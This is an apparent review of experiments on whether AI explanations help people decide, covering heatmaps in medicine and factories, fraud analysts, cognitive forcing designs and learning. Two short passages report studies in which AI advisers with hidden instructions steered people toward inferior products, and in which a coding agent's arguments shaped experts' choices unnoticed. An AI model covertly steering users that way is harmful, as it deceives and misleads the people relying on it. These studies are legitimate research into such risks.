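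Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted signs of low bone density, which are common in old people but unrelated to pneumonia.

| Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI | Ratings only | Ratings and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
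| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, participants who saw heatmaps were about two points more accurate than those who didn't, but the difference was not significant (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2 points). Heatmaps may still have helped, but even a gain of 7.2 points would have left clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

To use the heatmap as a warning, a clinician had to notice that it highlighted bone, realise that the model was picking up the patient's age, and conclude that its rating was worthless. Jabbour similarly said that clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating. A clinician who worked all this out would still have to go back to the history, the laboratory results and the X-ray to make a diagnosis, because a patient of 85 may well have pneumonia even if the model's rating is worthless.

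### Factory workers and radiologists

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) ran the two trials with the best results for heatmaps, reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*. They expected heatmaps to help professionals both follow correct predictions and override wrong ones.

The first trial ran at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, in the summer of 2021. The analysis covered 48 workers with an average of almost 14 years' experience. Each had up to 35 minutes to inspect photographs of 200 circuit boards, of which 28 had a defect such as a missing component. An AI gave each board a quality score from 0 to 100, and the workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect. Half the workers, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap showing where the board seemed to differ from a faultless one. According to the preprint, all the workers had a photograph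 of a faultless board for comparison, as is normal at Siemens.

In the second trial, held online in February and March 2024, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which contained at least one. They were shown the same kind of AI score as in the first trial, with or without a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced it.

In both trials, a participant who called everything healthy or faultless would have been right 86% of the time. Senoner and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy, the average of two rates:

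balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of faultless cases passed + share of faulty cases caught)

Passing everything gives a balanced accuracy of only 50%.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
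| Wrong predictions overridden | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 points in the factory (95% interval 3.3 to 12.0) and by 4.7 points among the radiologists (1.1 to 8.3). Workers took about five seconds per board and radiologists about ten seconds per X-ray, with or without heatmaps.

### Where the gains came from

The factory workers improved on every measure in the trial. On average, they caught about three more of the 28 defects, and the number of faultless boards they rejected fell from about eight to fewer than one. The radiologists found the same share of lesions with heatmaps as without, but their false alarms fell from about 14 to 10 among the 43 healthy X-rays. This reduction is useful because a false alarm can send a healthy patient for a CT scan.

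Workers with heatmaps overrode more of the AI's wrong predictions than those without, while radiologists with heatmaps overrode fewer. The gap between how often people followed right and wrong predictions rose from 79.9 to 95.5 points among the workers, but only from 30.1 to 32.9 among the radiologists. The radiologists seem to have improved mostly by agreeing more often with an AI that was usually right.

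The override rates depend on only five images per trial. The factory AI found 92.9% of the defects and had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%, so it misjudged five of the 200 boards, missing two defects and raising three false alarms. The same calculation gives two missed lesions and three false alarms for the X-ray AI. Every participant in a trial saw the same five errors, and a different five might have been much easier or harder to spot. Because there were so few errors, better overriding also contributed little to the factory result. Compared with workers who saw only the score, those with heatmaps followed on average about ten more of the 195 correct predictions and overrode about 0.5 more of the five wrong ones.

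Still, the factory trial is unusually strong evidence that an explanation can help. It tested experienced workers on their own work, with a real AI and a comparison group that saw the AI's score without a heatmap. Neither trial had an unaided group, so they don't show whether the score alone made people better or worse. But 73.1% of the workers with heatmaps had a higher balanced accuracy than the AI alone.

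### When an answer is cheap to check

Heatmaps helped factory workers catch errors but did little for hospital clinicians, perhaps because the two groups could use them differently. *In Search of Verifiability*, by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, offers an account of this kind, arguing that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer, and that a description of how the AI reached its answer usually doesn't let them do that.

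Their main example is a maze. Finding a way through a large maze is slow, but if the AI draws its route, a person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Some famous problems in computer science also have solutions that may take an enormous time to find but can be checked quickly.

Highlighted text is sometimes enough for a reader to check an AI's answer. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, the reader can check the answer by reading that sentence. But if an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader has to read the whole review to check, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. Haag may have found no clear difference between types of explanation because a single type, such as highlighting, can include both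 cases.

When people can check an answer reliably, even a poor AI is useful. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time. Somebody who is right 80% of the time alone could accept the AI's answer whenever it checked out and otherwise do the work herself. Her accuracy would be

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82

or 82%, which is better than either could do alone. If she couldn't check, she would have no way of knowing which one answer in ten to accept.

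Faithfulness matters less on this view, because an explanation can point to decisive evidence even if it misdescribes the AI's reasoning, and a faithful explanation may be of no use for checking. Fok and Weld limit this claim to single decisions. Someone who wants to learn how an AI generally behaves, or to find its faults, still needs faithful explanations.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier tests by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's recommendation. In 21 tests, including one with fraud analysts, it did not, and people with explanations failed to outperform the better of the unaided human and the AI. In three more tests without verification, people outperformed both, but they also did so when shown only the AI's recommendation and confidence. In the remaining five, the explanation allowed verification and people outperformed both. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld were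 classifying experiments whose results were already known. It would be stronger evidence if someone had rated the explanations without knowing the results.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proves that an explanation computed from the case and the model's prediction can't improve the decisions of a perfectly rational person who already sees both, because it contains no new information. For example, a heatmap of a circuit board can't show a perfectly rational inspector anything they couldn't work out from the photograph and the prediction. Any benefit must come from helping real people use information they would otherwise miss or misjudge.

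They therefore recommend calculating how much there is to gain before testing an explanation. The first step is to compare the best possible decisions by someone who uses all the details of each case with those by someone who ignores them. The second step is to measure how much of that gain people already achieve without the explanation. If people already achieve nearly all of it, even an excellent explanation will appear to fail.

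### The price of checking

People also have to be willing to check the AI's answer. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that overreliance is often a choice about effort. A person can accept the answer, check it, or solve the problem alone, and tends to pick whichever seems most worthwhile.

A simple version of the sum shows when checking is cheaper than working alone. Let s be the time it takes to solve a case unaided, c the time it takes to check the AI's answer, and a the share of answers that are right. Someone who checks every answer and solves only the cases that fail the check will spend on average

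c + (1 − a) × s

Checking the model's answer first saves time on average only if the check takes less than the time needed to investigate from scratch multiplied by the model's accuracy. Suppose a fraud analyst needs 240 seconds to investigate a payment from scratch, and the model is right 85% of the time. If an explanation lets her check its answer in 60 seconds, and she investigates from scratch when the answer is wrong, she spends an average of 96 seconds per payment. If checking takes 210 seconds, the average is 246, and she might as well ignore the model. She could also accept the recommendation without checking it, which takes almost no time. That option remains appealing unless the explanation makes checking quick enough or errors matter enough to her.

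Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five online experiments with 731 participants. People had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In the main experiment, 340 people solved mazes of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. Half saw only the AI's choice of exit, and half also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

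The highlighted route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes and made no difference in the smallest, as the researchers had predicted. They had also predicted a reduction in the medium mazes, but didn't find one. They attribute this to the medium mazes not being hard enough for the route to save much effort. That may be true, but their theory is difficult to test if a failed prediction can be explained by adjusting what counts as "hard".

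Further experiments varied more directly how hard the explanation was to check. Participants who had to trace the route themselves from a list of directions ("left, up, right") overrelied more than those who saw it highlighted, and about as much as those who got no explanation. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, no one accepted a wrong answer, though that group had only 15 people. Overreliance also fell when the bonus for a correct answer rose from one cent to 50 cents.

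These experiments are the best support for the account, because the researchers changed how much effort checking took and then watched what people did. But the mazes were a very favourable case. Each had one right answer, and anyone could recognise a wall. The simulated explanations also always exposed the AI's mistakes, whereas a real fraud model will often be wrong for reasons that look sensible.

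### How well the account fits the trials

In the factory trial, the heatmap marked one spot on the board and a photograph of a faultless board showed what that spot should look like, so the worker could see at a glance whether a component was missing. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the task with online workers who had no experience of circuit boards, heatmaps still raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points. That makes sense if the heatmap reduced the job to comparing two pictures.

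It is less clear how the heatmaps helped when the AI missed a defect. A mark shows a worker where to check for a suspected fault, but a board without marks may still be defective. To rule that out, she would have to search the whole board, as she would without a heatmap. Perhaps the heatmap faintly marked the two missed defects even though the overall scores were high. The published override rates combine missed defects with false alarms, so they don't show the heatmaps' effect on missed defects alone.

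The heatmap made it easy for the radiologists to find the right place, but not to judge what was there. They had no picture of the same patient's lungs without a lesion, and a small shadow can be hard to interpret even when looked at directly. The account therefore correctly predicts that they would not get much better at catching the AI's errors, but it doesn't explain why their accuracy rose anyway. It more likely rose because they agreed more often with an AI that was mostly accurate. If so, the AI would make them less accurate if it became unreliable.

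The account also predicted the hospital result well. Clinicians can't use a heatmap of an X-ray to verify a diagnosis that also depends on the patient's history and laboratory tests. Fok and Weld accept that an explanation can sometimes expose a flaw so blatant that people reject the recommendation, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. The biased models' heatmaps showed flaws almost as blatant, yet clinicians gained little from them, apparently because people need to recognise a flaw as well as see it.

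Verifiability doesn't explain every finding in Müller's review. Heatmaps can help people learn categories by teaching them what to look for, and this benefit appears later, when there is no AI answer to verify. Haag's analysis doesn't test whether verifiability matters, because it groups studies by type of explanation and risk of bias, not by how easily people could check the answers. Its few unusual results might come from tasks where answers were easy to check, or they might have nothing to do with checking.

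Operators have to make many decisions before anyone can verify them. No explanation can prove that a defendant will reoffend, because the outcome isn't known yet. The fraud analyst can check in seconds whether the delivery address matches the one in the customer's latest message, but she can't look up whether he will honestly acknowledge the purchase next month. A display can speed up the address check without making her any more certain about what the customer will do.

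### Later tests

An explanation can be quick to read but slow to check. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) describes an experiment that separates ease of reading from ease of checking. Participants judge whether an AI has correctly extracted facts from science news articles, when about 30% of its answers are wrong. One group has the original article, another has the three most relevant passages, and a third has a language model's justification of the answer. The passages shorten the search, but readers must still compare the answer with the source. The justification may be just as short, but readers who rely on it are trusting more AI output.

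The account could also explain why written reasons made no clear difference in the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues. All participants could open the source documents, so checking already took fairly little effort and the reasons had little to add. The evidence cards in the chest X-ray gaze study are less encouraging, because they showed people where to look but didn't clearly help them reject wrong advice.

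The effort of checking may also be why written explanations helped students in the study by Cohen and colleagues with law-school questions but did little for them on visual puzzles. Students could compare a claim about a text directly with the passage. Checking an explanation of a puzzle took more work, as it did for the people who had to trace written directions through a maze.

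## Explanations that raise confidence without improving decisions

An explanation can make an operator more confident in an answer without helping her check it. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) found this among professional fraud analysts, in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*. Their trial used real payments made to a large online retailer in autumn 2019. The retailer's model scores each payment from 0 to 1,000. Software approves payments that score under 500 and rejects those above 617. Analysts review the rest, where the model is least certain.

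Three analysts took part, all that were available for this work. They could approve a payment, decline it or escalate it to a senior colleague. The trial had seven arms of 500 payments each. In the first arm, analysts saw only the details of the payment, such as the addresses, the device and the card's history. In the second, they also saw the model's score. In three more arms, they saw the score and a list of the six inputs that had contributed most to it, calculated with TreeSHAP in one arm, LIME in another and TreeInterpreter in the third. TreeInterpreter, like TreeSHAP, is a method for models built from decision trees.

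The last two arms used placebo explanations, which look like explanations but carry no information about the model's reasons. One kind listed inputs picked at random. The other listed facts unrelated to fraud, such as the seconds on the payment's timestamp or whether the amount contained a 4.

### Counting the cost in dollars

About 15% of the payments were fraudulent, so an analyst who approved everything would have been about 85% accurate, which is better than the analysts did in any arm. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore used a measure they call percent dollar regret, which is the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a percentage of what the retailer would have earned if every decision had been correct.

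A genuine payment counts for four times its value, because the customer will probably buy again. Declining it loses only 0.8 times its value on average, since the customer may use another card and will usually come back. Approving a fraudulent payment loses three times its value, which covers the goods, the card company's charges and the risk of attracting more thieves.

Suppose an analyst reviews ten payments of $100, of which eight are genuine. Perfect decisions would earn the retailer $3,200. If she declines one genuine payment and approves one fraudulent one, she loses $80 on the first and $300 on the second, and her regret is 11.9%. If she catches both frauds but declines two genuine payments, she still makes two mistakes, but her regret is only 5%.

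The researchers estimated these costs from sales data and conversations with the analysts. They also tried a range of other values, and none produced a significant difference between the arms. They counted every escalated payment as correctly decided but added ten minutes to its decision time.

### Slower, surer and no better

| What analysts saw | Seconds per payment | Percent dollar regret | Accuracy | Fraud caught |
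|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 79.2 | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% |
| Details and score | 51.3 | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 67.3 | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 65.6 | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% |
| Score and LIME | 57.7 | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% |
| Score and random inputs | 56.3 | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% |
| Score and irrelevant facts | 62.2 | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% |

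The score alone saved almost 28 seconds per payment. About 22 of those seconds came from fewer escalations, which take ten minutes each and fell from 5.9% of payments to 2.2%. The analysts also said they were sure of their decision for 24% of payments, compared with 12% when they saw only the details.

Real explanations again slowed the analysts down without improving their decisions. The delay was statistically significant for TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter but not for LIME. LIME had both the highest accuracy and the highest regret of any arm, because analysts who saw it declined fewer genuine payments but missed more fraud. These differences could be due to chance, but they show how a bank that compared displays only on accuracy might pick the one that costs it the most.

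Analysts still reported more confidence when they saw an explanation. They were sure of their decision for 27% of payments with TreeSHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME, though the increase with TreeSHAP was not significant. They also rated the information on the screen highly more often, for 60% to 68% of payments compared with 54% for the score alone. If they had really felt more certain, they should have escalated fewer payments, but the escalation rate did not fall.

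With placebo explanations, the analysts' confidence fell back to about its level with the score alone. They rated the information lower than when they had seen only the payment details, even though those details were still on the screen. So they could tell that the placebos were poor. Yet regret was about the same as with real explanations, and the analysts escalated no more often.

They caught a smaller share of the fraud with every kind of explanation than with the score alone. Each arm contained only about 75 frauds, so a drop of ten points could easily be chance. The researchers describe the placebo arms as very similar to the others, but that is hard to reconcile with the 29.9% for irrelevant facts.

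### What three analysts can show

With only three analysts, the researchers couldn't give each display to a separate group. All three analysts saw the displays in the same order, first the payment details, then the score, then the explanations. Practice could therefore account for some of the rise in confidence. TreeSHAP was the first explanation the analysts saw, and it had the smallest effect on their confidence. But confidence fell with the placebos, which came last, so practice can't explain the whole pattern.

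Amarasinghe and colleagues suspected that the analysts had learned to ignore explanations by the end, because they took less time with random inputs than with TreeSHAP. But those figures included time added for escalated payments. Without it, the analysts averaged about 48 seconds per payment with TreeSHAP and 49 with random inputs, compared with 38 with the score alone. They seem to have spent just as long on each payment at the end but escalated fewer of them.

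In interviews afterwards, one analyst said they gave up on explanations that made no sense and worked faster as a result. Another read the explanations carefully and checked them. The experiment itself may have prompted at least some of this checking, so explanations might slow analysts less in everyday work. The analysts also received no feedback during the trial, whereas in their jobs they regularly learn which payments they got wrong. With feedback, they might have learned to use the explanations better. They asked for reasons they could easily verify against the rest of the payment's data.

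### The same analysts a year earlier

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier trial with the same three analysts for the same retailer, and its results seemed to favour explanations. The analysts were 62.0% accurate with the payment details alone, 51.0% with the score added, and between 56.5% and 59.7% with explanations as well.

| | 2021 trial | 2022 trial |
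|---|---|---|
| Share of payments that were fraudulent | 50% | 15% |
| Main measure of decisions | Accuracy | Percent dollar regret |
| Choices | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or escalate |
| Payments per arm | 200 or 300 | 500 |
| Placebo explanations | None | Two kinds |
| Change in accuracy from adding the score | −11.0 points | +5.6 points |
| Further change from adding explanations | +5.5 to +8.7 points | −1.3 to +1.0 points |

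Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the gain from explanations in the first trial as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues reported that it wasn't. Even if the gain was real, it offset only part of the drop in the analysts' performance when they first saw the score.

The choice of measure can't explain why the trials' results differ, because explanations didn't improve accuracy in 2022 either. The fraud rate's arithmetic effect on accuracy also can't explain the difference. If the analysts in the first trial had had the same false-positive and false-negative rates on a sample with 15% fraud, their accuracy would have been about 77% with the payment details, 72% with the score and 78% to 80% with explanations, so explanations would still have looked helpful.

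The first of those figures is almost the same as the 76.6% in the later trial, but 72% is ten points below the analysts' later result with the score. The results therefore differ mostly because the analysts did so badly with the bare score in 2021. One possible reason is that the artificial sample confused them. Analysts who expect most payments to be genuine will miss a lot of fraud when half are fraudulent, and a score that doesn't match their experience may lead them to miss more. Another possible reason is chance, since that arm had only 200 payments. The option to escalate may also have helped in the later trial by letting analysts pass on the hardest payments.

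The second trial is the better guide for a bank because it had more payments per arm and a realistic fraud rate. Neither trial tested counterfactuals or evidence that an analyst could check quickly.

### Reasons that give no reason

The idea of an empty explanation goes back to an experiment that Ellen Langer and two other psychologists published in 1978. A researcher approached people who were about to use a photocopier and asked to go first. When she had five pages to copy, 60% agreed to a plain request, 94% agreed if she said she was in a rush, and 93% agreed if she said "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing. When she had 20 pages, 24% agreed whether she gave the empty reason or no reason, and 42% agreed if she said she was in a rush.

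People seem to accept anything that sounds like a reason when little is at stake, and to consider the reason more carefully when they have something to lose by agreeing to a request. An analyst with hundreds of small payments to clear may be closer to the low-stakes case.

In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues tested the idea on software that recommends food. Thirty people saw its recommendations with no explanation, an empty one or a real one, and the empty explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones. But with so few people in each group, the study could have missed quite a large difference.

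Believing that an AI is helping can also raise people's confidence. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), participants solved word puzzles, and some believed that an AI was adapting the difficulty to suit them. Those participants expected to perform better, even though the difficulty never changed.

The fraud analysts were harder to fool, since they rated the placebo explanations lower. That may be because seconds on a timestamp are obviously irrelevant. The trial did not include plausible but false reasons, such as a fluent paragraph about a suspicious address, which would be a harder test.

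### Ratings and substitute tasks

Trials with professionals are expensive, so many developers instead ask people whether they like or trust an explanation, or use a proxy task, such as asking people to predict what the AI will recommend. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether either method identifies the display that helps people decide.

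Participants looked at photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a given percentage of each meal's nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time and explained its answers with either four photographs of meals it classed as similar or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. In the proxy task, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. Another 102 did the real task of judging the meals themselves, and 65 of them saw both kinds of explanation.

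| | Proxy task | Real task |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation that most people trusted more | Similar meals (58%) | Ingredients (65%) |
| Explanation that most people preferred | Similar meals (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong, with similar meals | 40% | 63% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong, with ingredients | 41% | 48% |

A developer who relied on the proxy task would have concluded that people performed equally well with both displays and preferred the similar meals. In the real task, people preferred the ingredients but caught fewer of the AI's errors with them. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

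Showing pictures of similar meals may have made errors easier to see. In one case the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and a row of pictures of fries made the mistake visible. A list of ingredients looks authoritative, and a reader has to check each item against the photograph to find the wrong one.

The proxy task also makes people study the explanation, because they can't predict the AI's answer without it, whereas in a real decision they can skip it. Asking people to talk about explanations may also change how they use them. When 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, eight preferred explanations that showed similar meals, as people had in the proxy task.

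People in the experiment who saw either kind of explanation were 74% accurate, compared with 68% for those who saw only the AI's answer, though the answer-only group had just 19 members. The experiment therefore doesn't show that explanations are useless, but it does show that people can rate the wrong explanation higher. The intensive-care doctors' ratings likewise didn't reflect how much they had looked at each explanation. The fraud analysts liked LIME least of the three methods in the first trial, but in the second they were surest of their decisions when they had it. They answered different questions in the two trials, so these results don't directly contradict each other.

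People can rate advice highly even when it is designed to mislead them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment with 233 people by Sabour, Liu and colleagues. Some participants consulted AI advisers with hidden instructions to promote an inferior option, such as a fitness tracker that would lock them into a subscription. These advisers raised the odds of preferring an inferior option roughly five- to eightfold. Yet in the financial scenarios, 86.8% of participants called one misleading adviser helpful and 78.9% the other, compared with 97.5% for a neutral adviser.

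### Trust and shifted responsibility

Confidence might lead to errors if people who feel they understand an AI also feel less need to check it. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) examined this in a March 2025 experiment with 200 online participants. They judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000, before and after seeing an AI's answer. About half also saw a SHAP explanation. The AI was 98% accurate in testing, but the researchers tampered with its inputs so that it was wrong about half of the cars.

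Participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one about once on average, and from wrong to right 0.6 times, so the AI made their answers worse overall. In ratings given afterwards, participants who found the AI more transparent also tended to trust its competence more and to assign it more responsibility for the outcome. Those who trusted its competence more or assigned it more responsibility also tended to switch to wrong answers more often.

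Among people with similar levels of trust and similar views about responsibility, those who found the AI more transparent made fewer wrong switches (a standardised direct link of −0.26). The indirect links through trust and responsibility ran the other way and added up to +0.43. Overall, people who found the AI more transparent therefore made slightly more wrong switches (+0.17).

This supports the idea that feeling informed can make people less careful, but it isn't evidence that the SHAP display caused the errors. Seeing the display correlated only about 0.1 with trust, with the responsibility people gave the AI and with wrong switches. In a group of 200, correlations that small could be due to chance. People also gave their ratings after making their decisions, so those who had followed the AI may have held it responsible because they had followed it. The AI was wrong half the time, so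 anyone who trusted it was likely to make errors.

### Experts who followed a coin flip

People may also be unaware of how much an AI has influenced them, or at least not mention it. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) tested this in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a study from Anthropic. Working with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, 50 professionals in causal analysis estimated the benefits of a farm advice programme and recommended whether to expand or end it.

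The analysis involved four choices with two defensible options each, such as how to measure a farm's productivity. For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it. Participants didn't know about the coin flips. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. If nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, its preference determined about 72% of the choices, and participants would have made the other 28% the same way regardless.

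Participants remembered most of their choices accurately, and more than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. A supervisor reading those reasons would have seen little sign that the agent had shaped the analysis.

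Following the agent was not overreliance, because both options were reasonable and adopting a good argument is a normal part of expert work. The agent always argued for its preference, so the experiment doesn't show how many people would have followed a bare recommendation. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started.

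### When acceptance is worth having

Supporters of explanations can argue that confidence and acceptance are valuable when the AI is usually right. In the meal experiment, AI recommendations raised people's accuracy from 46% to 72%. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), 55% of the farm analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. Confidence can also save work. The retailer's score led analysts to escalate far fewer payments, and regret did not rise.

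However, finished work can be a misleading sign of success. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals took the same data-science test with the same AI agent. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often accepted slower progress to check the agent's output.

Whether persuading operators improves their decisions depends on how often the AI is right in the cases where it changes their minds, which can be very different from its overall accuracy. Suppose a bank's fraud model is right about 85% of payments, and a new explanation persuades analysts to accept 100 recommendations they would otherwise have rejected. If the model is right about 60 of those, the bank makes 20 more correct decisions than before. If it is right about only 40, the bank makes 20 fewer, because many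 of the analysts' objections were sound.

The costs of the two errors also matter. With the retailer's figures, persuading an analyst to decline a $100 payment saves $300 if it is fraudulent and loses $80 if it is genuine. This pays if the model is right in more than 21% of the cases where she changes her mind. Persuading her to approve a payment gains $80 or loses $300, so the model has to be right in more than 79% of those cases. The same display could therefore make money on recommendations to decline and lose it on recommendations to approve.

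The argument for accepting the model's answer is weakest for the payments that analysts review. The retailer's software decides most payments by itself and sends analysts the ones the model is unsure about. If the model were reliable enough on those payments for analysts to accept its answer, the retailer could let the software decide them too and save the 50 to 80 seconds each review takes.

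## Interface designs that make people check

A bank that wants its analysts to check the model's answer can change what they have to do to reach the "decline" button. One such change is cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes the operator think before accepting a recommendation. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and pauses interrupt doctors who might otherwise settle on the first diagnosis that comes to mind. Vasconcelos and colleagues see such steps as a way to change how much effort a decision takes, since accepting a recommendation otherwise takes almost none.

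The table describes three forcing steps and three related designs as a fraud analyst would meet them.

| Design | What the analyst does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding first | Records "approve" or "decline" before the score appears | A full review of every payment |
| Delayed advice | Waits before the score appears | Lost time, even if she spends it looking out of the window |
| Advice on request | Clicks a button to see the score | She may not click when the model is right and she is wrong |
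| Partial explanation | Sees some of the reasons and works out the rest | Extra effort, and the missing part may contain the error |
| Explanation without a recommendation | Sees the reasons and draws her own conclusion | She may draw the wrong one when the model had the right one |
| Outcome feedback | Learns afterwards whether the payment was fraudulent | The bank needs to know the answer, and soon |

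Deciding before seeing the AI's answer can use up all the time the AI was supposed to save. In the earlier example, checking the model's answer first cut an analyst's average time per payment from 240 seconds to 96. If she has to decide first, every payment takes at least 240 seconds, unless she makes a careless guess, which defeats the purpose of having her decide first. A 30-second delay takes less time, but over 200 payments it adds up to an hour and 40 minutes.

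### A wait, a button or a first answer

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested the first three designs in the table. They showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. Participants chose both the ingredient to remove and its replacement from lists of about ten. A simulated AI identified the main source of carbohydrates in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it suggested replacing a different ingredient.

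Some participants worked without AI. Others saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a warning when the AI was unsure. In the forcing designs, participants had to click a button to see the same suggestion and explanation, wait 30 seconds for them, or give their own answer first and then revise it.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
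| Found the main source, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points and more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient despite wrong advice. Even with forcing, people found it much less often than those who had no AI. On the harder task of getting both choices right, forcing raised accuracy from 3% to 9% when the AI was wrong, but the fall in overreliance, from 30% to 26%, was not significant.

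Forcing made almost no difference to accuracy over all the meals, because people caught more of the AI's errors but also rejected or missed more of its good advice. The AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals and, judging from the averages, accuracy on the other three-quarters fell from about 72% to 67%. A bank would benefit from forcing only if accepting a wrong recommendation cost it more than rejecting a right one.

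The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, but they may not be equally good. The experiment was better suited to comparing forcing with ordinary advice than to comparing one forcing design with another, such as a button with a wait.

### Who benefited and who minded

Buçinca and colleagues reported that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The evidence that people disliked the forcing designs is mixed, although other accounts of the experiment often summarize the result that way. On five-point scales, participants rated the forcing designs slightly lower for trust (3.72 compared with 3.91) and for wanting to use them often (3.62 compared with 3.78), but neither difference was significant. They found the forcing designs more complex, but they didn't find the task harder.

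The evidence for the trade-off is mostly correlational. People who trusted and liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. This may be partly because people who trust an AI are more likely to follow it, whichever design they use.

The researchers also measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and split the participants at the median. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share who found the main source of carbohydrates by similar amounts in both halves, from 8% to 29% in the upper half and from 9% to 26% in the lower half. The share who got both choices right rose more in the upper half, from 2% to 11%, than in the lower half, from 3% to 6%, and only the upper half's gain was significant.

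Buçinca and colleagues concluded that forcing designs mainly help people who already like to think, and could widen the gap between them and everyone else. The results point in that direction, but a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other don't establish that the groups differ. The half of participants who liked thinking more also showed the clearest dislike of the forcing designs, which they trusted less than ordinary advice and were less keen to use. The other half rated both about the same.

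In *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, published in Communications of the ACM, Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist at the Catholic University of Milan, suggests that professionals may put up with more friction than the public. He adds that people usually abandon consumer products that demand mental effort. Buçinca and colleagues proposed forcing people to think through a decision only in the small share of cases where doing so is likely to improve it. For example, a bank could ask for a first judgement only on large payments. If it instead selected payments where the model was uncertain, it would miss the errors the model makes confidently.

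### Reasons without an answer

Another way to make people use an explanation is to remove the recommendation, so they can't get an answer without reading the reasons. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) tested whether people learn more this way. Learning requires people to process what they read, so it also gives some indication of whether they thought about the explanation.

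Participants compared pairs of meals and chose the one with more fat, protein, fibre or carbohydrates. Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados contain a lot of fat. The fact came up three times, with different meals. The first question measured what the person already knew, the second came with help, and the third measured what they had learned. The researchers scored improvement as

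normalised change = (later accuracy − first accuracy) / (1 − first accuracy)

Someone whose accuracy rose from 50% to 70% would score 0.4, because they closed two-fifths of the gap to 100%. If accuracy fell, the researchers divided the change by the initial accuracy instead.

Three experiments, with 251, 268 and 221 people, each tested one form of AI help. Every participant also answered some of the questions without AI. After some of these unaided questions, the screen showed only whether the answer was right, and after others it also gave the relevant fact.

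| Form of AI help | Improvement with the help | Learning from the help | Learning from "right" or "wrong" alone | Learning from "right" or "wrong" and the fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Own answer first, then both | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
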